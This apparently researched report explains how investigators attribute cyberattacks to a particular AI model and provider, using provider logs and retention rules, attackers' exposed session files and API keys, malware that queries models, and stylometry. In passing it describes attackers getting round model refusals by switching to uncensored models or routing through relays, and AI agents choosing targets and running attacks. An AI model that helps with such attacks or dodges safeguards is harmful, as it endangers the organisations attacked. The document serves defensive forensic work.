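# Identifying which AI model assisted an attack when each provider keeps its own logs

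## What attribution to a model means and who holds the records

Model attribution means identifying which AI model assisted a cyberattack or other malicious operation, and which company served that model. It differs from the usual kind of attribution, which seeks to identify the people or state behind an attack. The two often overlap, because the company that served the model may hold an account name, payment record or network address that leads to the attacker.

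A *provider* is a company that runs a model and answers requests to it, whether or not it built the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google run their own models. Cloud companies such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) also run models that others built. Each provider logs only its own traffic. No common register exists, and a model run on private hardware may leave no record outside that hardware.

### Six questions in one

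"Which AI did it?" combines at least six questions: whether the attacker used AI at all, which model family it was (such as Claude, GPT or Gemini), which version it was, which provider served it, which account sent the requests, and which person was behind the account.

Answering one of these questions often leaves the next one open. Anthropic sells Claude directly, but customers can also reach it through Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so knowing that an attacker used Claude does not identify the provider. An account may belong to someone whose credentials the attacker stole. The version can also be hard to determine. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, and Fable has extra safeguards. Writing style might not distinguish the two. The difference matters because only approved partners can use Mythos,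 which makes its list of possible accounts much shorter.

Victims, providers, police and regulators need to know different things about an attack. A company that has just suffered a break-in mostly wants to know how the attacker got in and what is missing. Knowing the provider's name helps when the company needs to ask for logs to be preserved. The provider wants to identify the account so it can close it, and the model version so it can repair whatever safeguard failed. Police want to identify the person responsible, and knowing the model mainly helps them find a company on which they can serve a legal demand. Regulators want to know the model and its provider. One reason is that the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the European AI Office and to national authorities, according to *Position* (2024), a paper that proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents.

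A case from May 2026 shows that a provider can confirm its platform was used without settling the most basic question, whether a model wrote the malicious code. Researchers linked a flood of malicious packages on RubyGems, a software registry, to OpenAI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. RubyGems suspended new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 packages. According to the AI Incident Database, OpenAI confirmed "platform use" but had not verified the claims about malicious uploads, and RubyGems could not confirm that an AI had written the packages.

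### How often published reports name a model

The public dataset *AI Hacking Incidents* gives some idea of how often investigations name a model. On 17 November 2026 it held 289 reported attacks since January 2023 in which someone had stated or credibly suspected that AI was used. A model's name appears in 119 of them, about 41 percent.

The compilers grade each entry by the strength of the evidence for AI use:

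- **Confirmed (146).** The provider, the victim, a government or the primary investigator states that the attacker used AI and has evidence for it, such as provider telemetry (recorded activity on its systems), recovered prompts, or malware that calls a large language model (LLM).
- **Strong (110).** A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from artifacts, for example code or comments that look LLM-written, without having observed the model at work.
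- **Suspected (33).** AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand, from a single secondary source, or no more than the attacker's own claim.

These grades concern only whether the attacker used AI, so an incident can have a high grade even if the model is unknown. The dataset includes deepfake fraud as well as hacking, and a recording of a cloned voice can confirm AI use without identifying the software that cloned it. Conversely, an attacker may boast of using a particular chatbot, but the boast is weak evidence. The figure of 119 is therefore not a count of successful model attributions.

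Each entry is one operation that a provider, security firm, government or news outlet reported publicly, so attacks that nobody noticed or wrote up are missing. The number of entries rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, which most likely reflects both more attacks and more attention to them. Only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers, and 31 are known only through an incident database.

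A smaller survey in *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks spread across separate sessions, had the same problem. It catalogued 24 real campaigns, concentrating on ones likely to have had LLM help. In 13, someone had directly observed the attacker's use of an LLM, through a vendor's telemetry or through calls to a model in deployed malware. In 5, the vendor had inferred it, or the only sign was in malware that nobody had seen deployed. In the remaining 6, it was unconfirmed. Nineteen of the 24 campaigns came from the threat reports of four companies: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A company can report what it finds in its own logs, so models from providers that look for misuse and publish the results will turn up more often than others, including models that attackers run on their own hardware, where there is no provider to report misuse.

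### The path of a request

An operator usually uses a model through a *harness*, the software that gives the model tools, runs its commands and returns the results. Coding agents such as Claude Code are harnesses. The harness combines the operator's instruction with the conversation so far and a description of the available tools, attaches a credential such as a key for the application programming interface (API, the channel through which programs use the model), and sends everything to the model.

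The request may go straight to the provider or through a *relay*, an intermediary that forwards requests under accounts other than the user's own. If it goes through a relay, the provider's log shows the relay's account. The provider checks the credential, ties it to an account and runs the model. The reply, which may be text or a request to use a tool, returns along the same path. If the model requests a command, the harness runs it, often on a machine the operator controls, and sends the result to the model in the next request. An agent can repeat this loop many times in one session.

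Where a tool runs determines who sees its effects. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the tool for running shell commands as "client-side", meaning it runs in the customer's environment. Screenshots from Anthropic's computer-use tool also stay there. The provider receives the model's proposed command and any output the harness returns, but not the resulting traffic between attacker and target. For web fetching, however, Anthropic retrieves the page itself, and the website may keep its own record of the request. Third-party tool servers are another store of records, and OpenAI warns customers that data sent to them falls under the third parties' own retention rules.

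The evidence along this path is scattered as follows.

| Party | What it can record | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's machine and harness | Prompts, replies and tool calls in a session record; API keys; the name of the requested model | Proof that a relay really used the model it advertised |
| Relay | The user's connection and payment details; requests and replies; the account it used with the provider | Activity on the operator's machine that never enters a request |
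| Provider | Account, credential, times, model version; prompts and outputs while it keeps them; results of safety checks | The person at the keyboard; direct sight of the target; the end user, if a relay stands between |
| Cloud company that sells access to a model which another company runs | Customer identity and billing | Prompts and outputs |
| Model's developer, if a cloud company runs the model | Perhaps nothing about the individual request | Account and content |
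| Outside tool server | The calls it received, their contents and times | The rest of the conversation |
| Victim | Network requests, commands, files, messages | Prompts, and usually any direct sign of the model |

Which company holds the records of a customer's use of Claude depends on the service the customer uses. Anthropic is the *data processor*, the party that handles content on the customer's behalf, for its own API, for Claude Platform on AWS, and for the Google Cloud offering that Anthropic manages. AWS has that role for Amazon Bedrock, its other service that sells Claude. AWS's *Data retention* states that the prompts and outputs AWS keeps stay within its own boundary and that the model's developer does not receive them. Anthropic could therefore search all its logs and find no trace of an attack that a Claude model assisted through Bedrock.

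Microsoft Foundry splits the records differently. Anthropic processes the prompts and outputs, while Microsoft manages identity and billing, according to a customer's summary of Microsoft's documentation (Meyer, 2026, *Clarification Need*). An investigator could therefore need Anthropic for the content and Microsoft for the customer's identity.

The published accounts for Google Cloud conflict. Google tells customers they must enable sharing of prompts and responses with Anthropic for abuse monitoring to use Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic writes that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. It would be safest to ask both companies.

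### How long the records last

A provider can only search what it still has. For consumer apps the periods come from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*. Developers and businesses that use an API fall under separate terms, which for Anthropic are in Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* and for Google's cloud partly in Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Some business customers also have *zero data retention*, an arrangement under which the provider does not store their prompts and outputs after answering. In the companies' 2026 policies the main periods are these:

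| Provider | Consumer app | API or cloud service | Zero data retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Saved chats: until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days. Temporary chats: up to 30 days | Abuse-monitoring logs: up to 30 days by default. Some features store content until the customer deletes it | No prompts or responses in the abuse logs, with narrow exceptions |
| Anthropic | Chats: until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days. Flagged chats: up to 2 years | Up to 30 days as standard. Flagged content: up to 2 years | No content after the reply, unless flagged or subject to a legal duty |
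| Google | 18 months by default. Temporary chats, or chats with activity saving off: 72 hours. Chats that human reviewers have read: up to 3 years | Suspicious prompts: up to 90 days, for customers on the standard online terms. Prompts and responses for "Advanced AI" partner models: up to 30 days | Partner models: by approval, for some models. Gemini: the customer must avoid or switch off several storage features |
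| AWS (Bedrock) | Not applicable | Claude Fable 5 and 5.1: up to 30 days. Claude Opus 4.8: none | AWS blocks requests to models that require retention, unless it has approved an exception |

Google's "Advanced AI" category covers all versions of Claude Fable and Mythos and OpenAI's flagship GPT families. Either OpenAI or Google can therefore hold the log for the same OpenAI model, depending on where the customer bought access. Microsoft also sells OpenAI models, and says a system on that service may capture a sample of prompts and completions when it detects possible misuse.

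A victim who discovers a break-in after six weeks may be too late for an ordinary API log kept for thirty days, unless an automated system flagged the requests at the time. Logs for older Claude models could be gone sooner, since Anthropic states in its developer documentation that it does not retain API conversation content by default except for its most capable models. Flagged content may be kept for up to two years and, under the general policies, its classification scores for up to seven. The surviving records therefore come disproportionately from attacks that the provider's classifiers had already noticed. Legal duties can override the ordinary schedule, and OpenAI had to explain to its users how one court order affected their data.

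Providers may also keep the content of a chat without the user's identity, or account records without the content. Google disconnects chats from the user's account before it sends them to outside reviewers, and keeps them for up to three years. Anthropic may keep chats in de-identified form for up to five years if the user allows training on them. These records might help to show that a model produced some text, but would be little use for finding the account. Under zero data retention, some account records can remain without the content. OpenAI's exclusion covers customer content, and OpenAI classes account, billing and usage records separately as "system data". Google continues to record billing metadata such as counts of tokens, the small units of text that models process. Anthropic retains the results of its safety classifiers. A provider might therefore be able to show that an account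 used a model heavily during an attack, but not what it used the model for.

The two largest independent labs have moved in different directions on data retention. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required retention of at least 30 days for its most capable models on every platform that offers them. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2. The company argues that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so a system that inspects each request and then deletes it will miss the pattern. However, eligible businesses can get temporary zero retention for the Fable models while Anthropic introduces a scheme that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure they control.

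OpenAI accepts the point about patterns but wants to keep zero retention. Its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems examine related interactions while the content stays on the customer's infrastructure, or on OpenAI's, encrypted with keys the customer holds. OpenAI staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that the system is for eligible enterprise and API customers, and that OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not apply to its Free, Plus, Go and Pro users.

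This may well work for detecting misuse, but it is weaker for attribution afterwards because the customer holds the prompts and can choose whether to share them. That is fine if the customer is an honest company whose employee or stolen key caused the trouble, but much less so if the customer is the attacker. As a fallback, OpenAI reserves the right, after written notice, to make models ineligible for zero retention for a specific customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks.

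### Candidate sets and likelihood ratios

When no log identifies the model, investigators have to infer it from traces, and the result depends on which models they consider. Suppose a researcher collects text from ten models, hides the labels and has a program sort the samples by model. This is a *closed-set* test, because the true model is certain to be among the ten. In an *open-set* test, it may not be. Real investigations are nearly always open-set, since the attacker may have used an eleventh model, a modified copy of one of the ten, or no model at all. A program that can only choose among the ten will name one of them even if a human wrote the text, so high accuracy on a closed-set test does not guarantee accuracy in a real case.

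The *likelihood ratio* is a way to state how much a piece of evidence is worth. For evidence E and a model M, it is the probability of E if the attacker used M, divided by the probability of E if the attacker did not:

LR = P(E | M) / P(E | not M)

A ratio above 1 supports the use of M, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of exactly 1 is no help. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the overall judgment:

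posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Say investigators start with a 20 percent chance that the attacker used M, which is odds of 1 to 4. They recover a script with a formatting habit that appears in 60 percent of M's scripts and 5 percent of scripts from other sources. The ratio of those rates is 12, so the odds become 3 to 1 and the probability rises to 75 percent. Now suppose the 5 percent came from a test that left out a close relative of M with the same habit, and that this relative accounts for a fifth of the cases in which the attacker did not use M. The rate for other sources becomes 0.2 × 60 percent + 0.8 × 5 percent, or 16 percent. The ratio drops to 3.75 and the probability to about 48 percent.

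A prior based on the models named in published incident reports would be biased toward providers that investigate and publish. Investigators can multiply the ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent given whether the attacker used M. Two quirks from the same harness, for example, are closer to one piece of evidence than to two.

A ratio also depends on the question being asked. If the same Claude model answers through Anthropic's API and through Bedrock, its prose will look much the same, so the prose has a ratio near 1 between those two providers, even if it is very distinctive of Claude. A Bedrock key on the attacker's disk is strong evidence of the provider but weak evidence of which of Bedrock's many models the attacker used.

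## Session records and keys that attackers leave behind

An outside investigator's most direct evidence is usually a copy of the attacker's files. Many harnesses keep a *session record*, a file on the user's machine that stores prompts, replies and tool calls. The same machine often holds settings, API keys and standing instructions for the model. Police may seize such a machine, but in the best-documented cases of 2026 the attackers left theirs open to the internet by mistake.

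| File or trace | Model | Harness | Account or person | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Session record | Often the name of the requested model | Usually clear from the format | Language, user names, sometimes pasted passwords | Time of each message, if the harness saves it |
| Settings file | The model the user selected | Yes | Sometimes a key | When the file last changed |
| Instruction or memory file | Seldom | Often | Language, habits, file paths | When the file last changed |
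| API key | Not by itself | No | The provider can look up the account | The provider may know when someone created and used it |
| Service address | Sometimes narrows the choice | No | Points to a provider or relay | A retired address can help with dating |

Instruction and memory files hold text that the harness gives the model in every session, so the user doesn't have to repeat it. They can reveal a lot about the user. One Russian-speaking fraudster's memory file contained file paths with the operator's user name in them, and a French-speaking hacker's instruction file contained working notes in French.

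### Files from exposed servers

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the networking company's threat research group, published a study of prompt logs from attackers' machines. The machines ran Claude Code, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, the AI code editor Cursor or Google's Gemini. Nick Biasini of Talos explained in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers had exposed the files online through their own security mistakes.

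Talos calls the corpus "significant" but does not give its size. The amount of material per case varies a lot. A bulk-mail operation left five sessions. A Brazilian Portuguese speaker who probed websites for weaknesses left 64, in which the model issued more than 500 shell actions. A Chinese speaker who wanted free access to AI services and live camera feeds left two sessions, which together contain over 4,200 tool actions.

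The published study probably reveals much less about which models attackers used than the logs do. Talos mostly writes "AI" or "the model" in its case studies, so readers cannot count how many operations used Claude, GPT or Gemini. At least one operation used more than one model, because a Spanish-speaking attacker spent a long time trying to persuade a model that kept refusing, then switched to an "uncensored" one, which did the work. An investigator with only the first part of that record could easily have named the wrong model.

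The security firm CrowdStrike gave more detail about models in its report of 21 October 2026 on four hacking groups active between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) summarizes WIRED's account of the report. The groups worked in Chinese, Indonesian, Russian, and a mix of Spanish and English. CrowdStrike could examine their AI infrastructure because each group had exposed it on web servers. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

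The Spanish- and English-speaking group compromised at least 15 organizations in a campaign against Argentine health care. It used Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Claude Code agent directed the attack and another carried it out. The Chinese-speaking group broke into government targets in Brazil and Colombia, using mainly Claude Opus 4.8, but also Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat.

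*Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's conclusion that AI agents in these campaigns made decisions and executed commands, rather than only helping to write tools. There is therefore good evidence of which models took part and what they did, but weaker evidence of who served them. The Chinese-speaking group, for example, reached Claude through a relay based in China. Anyone can download and run DeepSeek's open-weight models, so a name such as DeepSeek V4 Pro does not show whose computers the model ran on.

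### Connecting the model to the attack

A session record found next to a set of attack tools does not prove that the model helped make them. Talos found a Turkish speaker who had planted cryptocurrency miners on other people's machines, with as many as 582 connected at once. AI was present throughout this person's servers, but the recovered conversations were about administering servers and fixing code, and did not directly connect the AI to the mining tools.

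In the French speaker's case, Talos recovered no conversation, but it had the instruction file, which described a system for stealing credentials and told the assistant how to build it. A permissions file listed 121 types of command that the assistant could run without asking. Talos also recovered the finished tools, a list of 9,180 target hosts and output from 54 victims. Together, these files are good evidence that AI helped to build the system.

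A record can also leave unclear whether a crime occurred. Attackers often tell models that they are doing authorized security testing, and real testers say the same. The Brazilian operator's 64 sessions included signs of legitimate consulting work, but also password attacks on a server the operator had acknowledged was not the target's.

In July 2026, Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, published a case in which a Chinese-speaking attacker ran DeepSeek through Hermes Agent, an open-source harness. The attacker sent the agent orders over Telegram. In response to one order, the agent started a file server in the attacker's home directory, which exposed the whole workspace to the internet, including settings, API keys, target lists, command history and session logs. Andy Piazza of Unit 42 told IT Brew, in *Unit 42 uncovers AI enabled autonomous hacking campaign*,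 that the team could read the attacker's instructions to the models.

The workspace contained settings for four AI tools, with very different evidence of use:

| Tool | Model in the settings | Route | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes Agent | DeepSeek | DeepSeek's own API | Session logs of attempted attacks |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | Third-party proxy | No chat logs; Codex had full access to folders of attack code |
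| Claude Code | Opus | The same proxy | Ten entries in three sessions: model checks, connection tests and one request to install software |
| Qwen Code | GLM-5, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Alibaba Cloud's API | Two sessions |

Only the DeepSeek logs show a model working on an attack. In a session on 7 May 2026, the attacker gave DeepSeek an initial task, and it then chose its own targets. It found 84 servers running Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, and tried to break into the one that looked vulnerable. When that failed, it compared other products and moved on to n8n, a workflow tool. It found three servers with vulnerable versions, but the forms it needed required a login. The recovered log ends without a successful break-in.

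The same attacker also took data from three organizations and ran commands on 11 other servers, but Unit 42 classes those attacks as manual. The files are therefore strong evidence that the attacker used DeepSeek and Hermes Agent in the campaign that failed, but they do not show that DeepSeek assisted the thefts.

Codex might have helped with the successful attacks. Unit 42 thought it notable that the folders open to Codex matched the successful campaigns, but it could not verify that the attacker had used Codex there, partly because the attacker had limited what the tool stored. OpenAI, which had its own records, told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that broke its rules and that it had already disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign. The attacker therefore probably tried OpenAI's models, but this does not establish that the models contributed to a particular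 break-in.

The attacker was trying out several products, so the settings file would have been on the machine whether or not Claude helped. The file is only weak evidence that Claude was involved in an attack, with a likelihood ratio not much above 1, and the ten harmless entries are slight evidence that Claude was not.

### Malware that calls a model

Some malware contacts a model while it runs, for example to get new code or commands. This malware has to carry a means of reaching the model, so an investigator who recovers a copy may not need the attacker's machine to identify the model. According to Akamai, an internet infrastructure company, a typical request must contain a key, a model name and the messages for the model to answer.

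In June 2025, Google found an early example, malware called PROMPTFLUX, which prompted Gemini to rewrite the malware's code so that antivirus software would not recognize it. *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2025) reports that the program contained an API key, sent its requests to the Gemini API and specified the model "gemini-1.5-flash-latest". It also saved the model's replies in a log file on the infected computer. A single sample could therefore point to the provider, the model and the account, and the infected computer might also contain the replies.

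The "latest" in the name meant the API would use the newest stable release, so the exact version depended on the date of the request. One variant asked Gemini to rewrite the entire program every hour but keep the key. Investigators could then still use the key as an *indicator*, a trace to search for elsewhere, after the rest of the code had changed. Google judged that PROMPTFLUX was still in development and could not yet compromise a victim's network. Google disabled the associated assets, which was easier than usual because it was both the investigator and the provider.

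In 2025, APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used malware called LameHug against Ukraine. Google, which calls it PROMPTSTEAL, had not previously observed malware querying an LLM in a live operation. The program was disguised as an image generator. It prompted a model for Windows commands to collect system information and copy documents, ran the commands without checking them, and sent the results to the attackers.

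The requests named Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a model developed by Alibaba, but they went through the API of Hugging Face, a platform for open models. An investigator looking for the account would therefore start with Hugging Face. *Prompts as Code & Embedded Keys*, by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, reports 284 different Hugging Face keys across the samples. The keys had already appeared in a dump of leaked credentials in 2023, so their owners were probably victims of theft rather than members of APT28.

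Because the malware ran on victims' computers, its requests would normally have come from the victims' network addresses. Searching the provider's records for the keys might therefore uncover more victims, but it would be less likely to lead to the attackers.

### From a key to an account

The form of a key often identifies the provider. SentinelLABS notes that Anthropic's keys began with "sk-ant-api03", while OpenAI's contained "T3BlbkFJ", which is "OpenAI" in a common text encoding. It searched for patterns like these in a year's worth of files on VirusTotal, a service to which people upload suspicious files, and found more than 7,000 files containing over 6,000 different keys. Almost all were harmless files. Many developers leave keys in their software by accident, so a key is useful for finding an account only after other evidence shows that the file is malicious.

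The search turned up one previously unreported program, MalTerminal, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write ransomware or code to control a computer remotely. It contained a service address that OpenAI had retired in early November 2023, so SentinelLABS inferred that someone wrote the program before then. That inference is reasonable, though a developer could have copied the address from an outdated example later. SentinelLABS found no sign that anyone had used MalTerminal in an attack.

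Given a key, the provider can look for the account it belongs to, the account's billing details, the network addresses the key was used from, and the time and model of each request. Some of these records may remain after the prompts and replies are gone.

Many APIs return a unique request identifier with each reply, and a harness may save it in the session record. If the provider still has the matching log entry, it could confirm which account sent the request, when, and which model answered. An identifier from a relay would only help the relay find the request in its own records.

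Some attackers in the Talos study appeared to use compromised business accounts and API tokens. Tracing such a key would lead the provider to the company that had lost control of it. The next step would be to find out how the key leaked and which IP addresses it was used from afterwards.

A key may also lead to an account that the attacker did not use to get help from a model. In 2025, Microsoft's *SesameOp novel backdoor uses OpenAI Assistants API for command and control* described malware that communicated with its operators through an OpenAI service. Microsoft shared its findings with OpenAI, which disabled a key and an account that the attacker had probably used. OpenAI found that the account had made only limited API calls and had not otherwise used its models or services. An investigator who traced the key but did not check how the account was used might have concluded that GPT had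 assisted the attack.

### Forged files, wrong model names and careless attackers

A session record is an ordinary file, and anyone who controls the machine can edit it, delete parts of it or write a new one. An attacker might do this to blame another company's model or to make human work look automated. A record's length is weak evidence that it is real, since a model could write a long and plausible fake.

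The best way to check session records is to compare them with records the attacker does not control. If a session shows a command running against a server at 14:05, the server's own log should show the same activity at about that time. In Talos's mining case, logs from the mining pool confirmed payments to the attacker's wallet, so the evidence for those payments does not depend on the AI files. The Unit 42 report describes no test for forged files. OpenAI found a linked account, which supports the claim that the attacker tried its models, but the report mentions no similar confirmation from DeepSeek, whose model was at the center of the case. The logs fit well with the other files on the server, and there is no particular reason to suspect forgery, but a court may demand more formal proof of where the files came from.

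A genuine settings file can still contain the wrong model name, because relays sometimes substitute one model for another. The name of the harness doesn't reliably identify the model either. The attacker in the Unit 42 case had set up Qwen Code to use models from several Chinese companies, and the Chinese-speaking group CrowdStrike described had other AI tools ready as fallbacks. In the Unit 42 case, the DeepSeek label is fairly reliable because the requests went straight to DeepSeek's own API, but the GPT-5.4 and Opus labels are less reliable because those requests went through a proxy.

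Public cases also come disproportionately from attackers who made mistakes. Talos, CrowdStrike and Unit 42 all relied on files that attackers had exposed. So did Hunt.io and Bob Diachenko (2026) in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, where an open directory on a server revealed another operation that used Hermes Agent. Such studies will mostly miss attackers who protect their servers. They will also miss many who use a chatbot in a web browser, because that usually doesn't leave the detailed local record that a coding agent does.

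This makes the cases a poor guide to which models attackers prefer. Axios, citing the Talos study, reported that hackers mostly used closed models, but the study drew on logs from tools such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, whose users would mostly use closed models anyway. Attackers who run models on their own hardware may leave similar local files, but no outside provider can confirm them.

The bias toward careless attackers may weaken as agents do more of the work. In the Unit 42 case, the attacker had emptied folders of attack code after use and limited Codex's records, but the agent caused the exposure through its choice of directory for its file server.

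## Identifying a model from the text and code it wrote

Investigators often can't find the attacker's session records or keys and have only what the attacker sent or left on the victim's systems, such as phishing emails, a ransom note or a script. They can try *stylometry*, which infers the author of text or code from measurable writing habits. Scholars developed it for human authors, but it also works on language models, which differ in word choice, layout and program structure.

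### From samples to a score

The first step is to collect samples from known models. Every candidate model should answer the same prompts, or a program trained on the samples might learn to tell topics apart instead of models. If the unknown text is a Python script that steals passwords, the best samples would be Python scripts for similar jobs.

The investigator then turns each sample into numbers, called features. Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025), in *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, list many of the features that researchers use, including these:

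| Feature | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Word choice | How often each word or short phrase appears |
| Character sequences | How often each short run of characters appears, including spaces and punctuation |
| Layout | Tabs or spaces, the position of braces, blank lines |
| Comments | How many there are, how long they are, and whether they stand on their own lines |
| Names in code | Average length; "user_name" or "userName" |
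| Code structure | Depth of nesting, types of loop, which elements of the syntax tend to follow each other |

Next, the investigator trains a classifier, a program that learns which combinations of features go with which model. A simple classifier gives each feature a weight for each model and adds up the weights. A neural network can instead learn its own features from the raw text, which usually makes it more accurate but harder to explain.

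Finally, the investigator measures the classifier's accuracy on samples it has not seen, then runs it on the unknown text. The classifier usually gives each candidate a percentage, and the percentages add up to 100. A score of 90 percent for Claude does not mean there is a 90 percent chance that Claude wrote the text, because the score covers only the classifier's own candidates and leaves out all the other evidence in the case. A likelihood ratio is more useful. It divides how often text by Claude gets a score like this by how often text from other sources does.

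### Prose from five vendors

In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and collected 11,000 replies from each. They trained a neural network on 10,000 replies per model and tested it on the remaining 1,000 from each. It identified the right model 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

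To find out where the signal was, the researchers removed parts of the text and trained new classifiers on what was left. With the punctuation and formatting gone and the words in random order, accuracy was still 88.9 percent, so a lot of the signal is in word choice. For example, ChatGPT often wrote "certainly" and "overall", while Claude preferred "according to" and "based on". Classifiers trained on formatting alone, with the other text replaced by "xxx", reached 73.1 percent.

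The result probably doesn't depend on one set of prompts. For four smaller open models, classifiers trained on one collection of prompts and tested on another were right 88 to 99 percent of the time. Asking these models to write a single short paragraph reduced accuracy from 96.3 to 93.0 percent, and asking for text without formatting reduced it to 91.4 percent. The settings that control how randomly a model picks its words hardly mattered. Classifiers did little better than chance at telling one model's outputs apart by these settings, so an investigator probably doesn't need to know which ones the attacker used.

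Related models are much harder to separate. For four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, accuracy was 59.8 percent, against 25 percent for guessing.

All of these tests were closed-set, but Sun and colleagues also trained a classifier on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Microsoft's Phi-4, then gave it text by Grok. It labeled 82.8 percent of the Grok replies as ChatGPT. An investigator who had not thought of Grok would have got the same wrong answer from most samples.

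### Source code

Code gives a model less freedom than prose, because a program has to follow the rules of its language and perform its task. Classifiers have still done very well when the list of candidates is short. Bisztray and colleagues studied C programs that eight models wrote from 300 task templates with variable details, such as the size of a list to sort. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, collected 50,000 server programs from 20 models. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Code Fingerprints*, used solutions by ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen to programming puzzles in four languages, and tested on 228 puzzles excluded from the training data.

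| Study | Language | Candidates | Best accuracy | With less surface style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bisztray and colleagues | C | 5 models from different vendors | 95.4% | One classifier fell from 92.7% to 85.5% without comments |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | JavaScript | 5 GPT models | 95.8% | 90.0% after a tool shortened the names |
| Tihanyi and colleagues | JavaScript | 20 models | 86.8% | 83.6% after a tool shortened the names |
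| Guo and colleagues | C, Go, Java, Python | 4 models | 98.4% | 92.7% for code without comments |

The abstract of the JavaScript study reports 88.5 percent accuracy for 20 models, which is higher than the figure in its detailed results. By either figure, accuracy fell as the number of candidate models grew.

Comments help a lot in identifying a model, but the code itself also differs between models. Tihanyi and colleagues compared programs by their data flow, meaning how values pass from one variable to another. By this measure, two programs by the same model were on average about twice as similar as two programs by different models. This probably explains why their classifiers still worked after a tool replaced the variable names with short, meaningless ones.

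The evidence on how well classifiers handle unfamiliar code is mixed. Tihanyi and colleagues generated 500 new programs for tasks not in their data, and accuracy fell by only one or two points. Guo and colleagues ran a harder test, training a classifier on C, Go and Java and testing it on Python. It was right 93.5 percent of the time on code with comments but only 69.7 percent on code without them. The style of a model's English comments seems to carry over between programming languages better than its coding habits do.

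*Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) tested five models and found that asking a model whether it wrote a given script barely works. The models scored between 49 and 58 percent on a measure that gave equal weight to their own code and other models' code, so guessing would score 50 percent. GPT-5 never labeled a program as its own in 1,668 tries, while Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled most of the programs they were shown as their own.

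Models were sometimes worse than chance at recognizing other models' code. Barkhordar and Thapa gave GPT-5.3-Codex pairs of programs, one by Claude Opus 4.6 and one by Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and asked which one Opus had written. It was right 7.8 percent of the time. Opus included a *docstring*, a short description at the start of a function, in only 7 of its 257 solutions, while Claude Haiku 4.5 included one in 98 percent of its solutions. A judge might reasonably expect all Claude models to document their code as Haiku does, and human analysts with a fixed idea of how Claude writes could make the same mistake.

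### Larger sets of candidates

Results are much worse with many models and more varied code. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026) contains code from 77 models in 11 families. Classifiers had to label each sample with a model family or as human-written. The best classifier scored 32.8 out of 100 on macro-F1, which accounts for missed cases and false matches in each class and weights all classes equally. Random guessing scored 5.7. The average score across all classifiers was 14.9 for models whose code was in the training data and 4.6 for new models from the same families.

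Orel and colleagues used standard classifiers and did not try to get the best possible result, so these numbers are not an upper limit. The families are also broad, averaging about six models each. But an investigator faces a similar variety of models and code, so the benchmark is probably a better guide to a real case than a test with four or five models. It does not include Claude, which was used in several of the attacks described above.

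The benchmark's best classifier labeled 80.7 percent of OpenAI's code as OpenAI's. It gave the same label to 21.7 percent of the code by Phi, 16.4 percent by Qwen, 13.1 percent by DeepSeek and 0.1 percent by humans. The likelihood ratio for OpenAI is therefore about 3.7 against Phi, 4.9 against Qwen, 6.2 against DeepSeek, and several hundred against a human. In this dataset, the label is strong evidence that AI wrote the code but only modest evidence that the AI was OpenAI's. Similarly, Google concluded, partly from style, that AI had helped develop an exploit, but the style did not show which model.

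Some of the errors would also mislead investigators about where to search. The classifier labeled more than half of the Gemini samples as Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, for which there may be no provider log.

### A theoretical limit and what it leaves open

Better classifiers and more data should improve these results, but there may be a limit. *Can adversarial attacks by large language models be attributed?* (Cebrian, Abeliuk and Telle, 2024; published in *PLOS Complex Systems* in February 2026) uses formal language theory to examine whether such a limit exists.

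A *formal language* is a set of strings, here all the outputs a model could produce. An investigator sees a model's outputs one at a time and, after each one, guesses which model produced them. Every possible output appears eventually, but an adversary can choose the order. The investigator succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right. The computer scientist E. Mark Gold introduced this standard, called identification in the limit, in 1967.

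Whether the investigator can always succeed depends on the number of candidates and on whether the models have probabilities:

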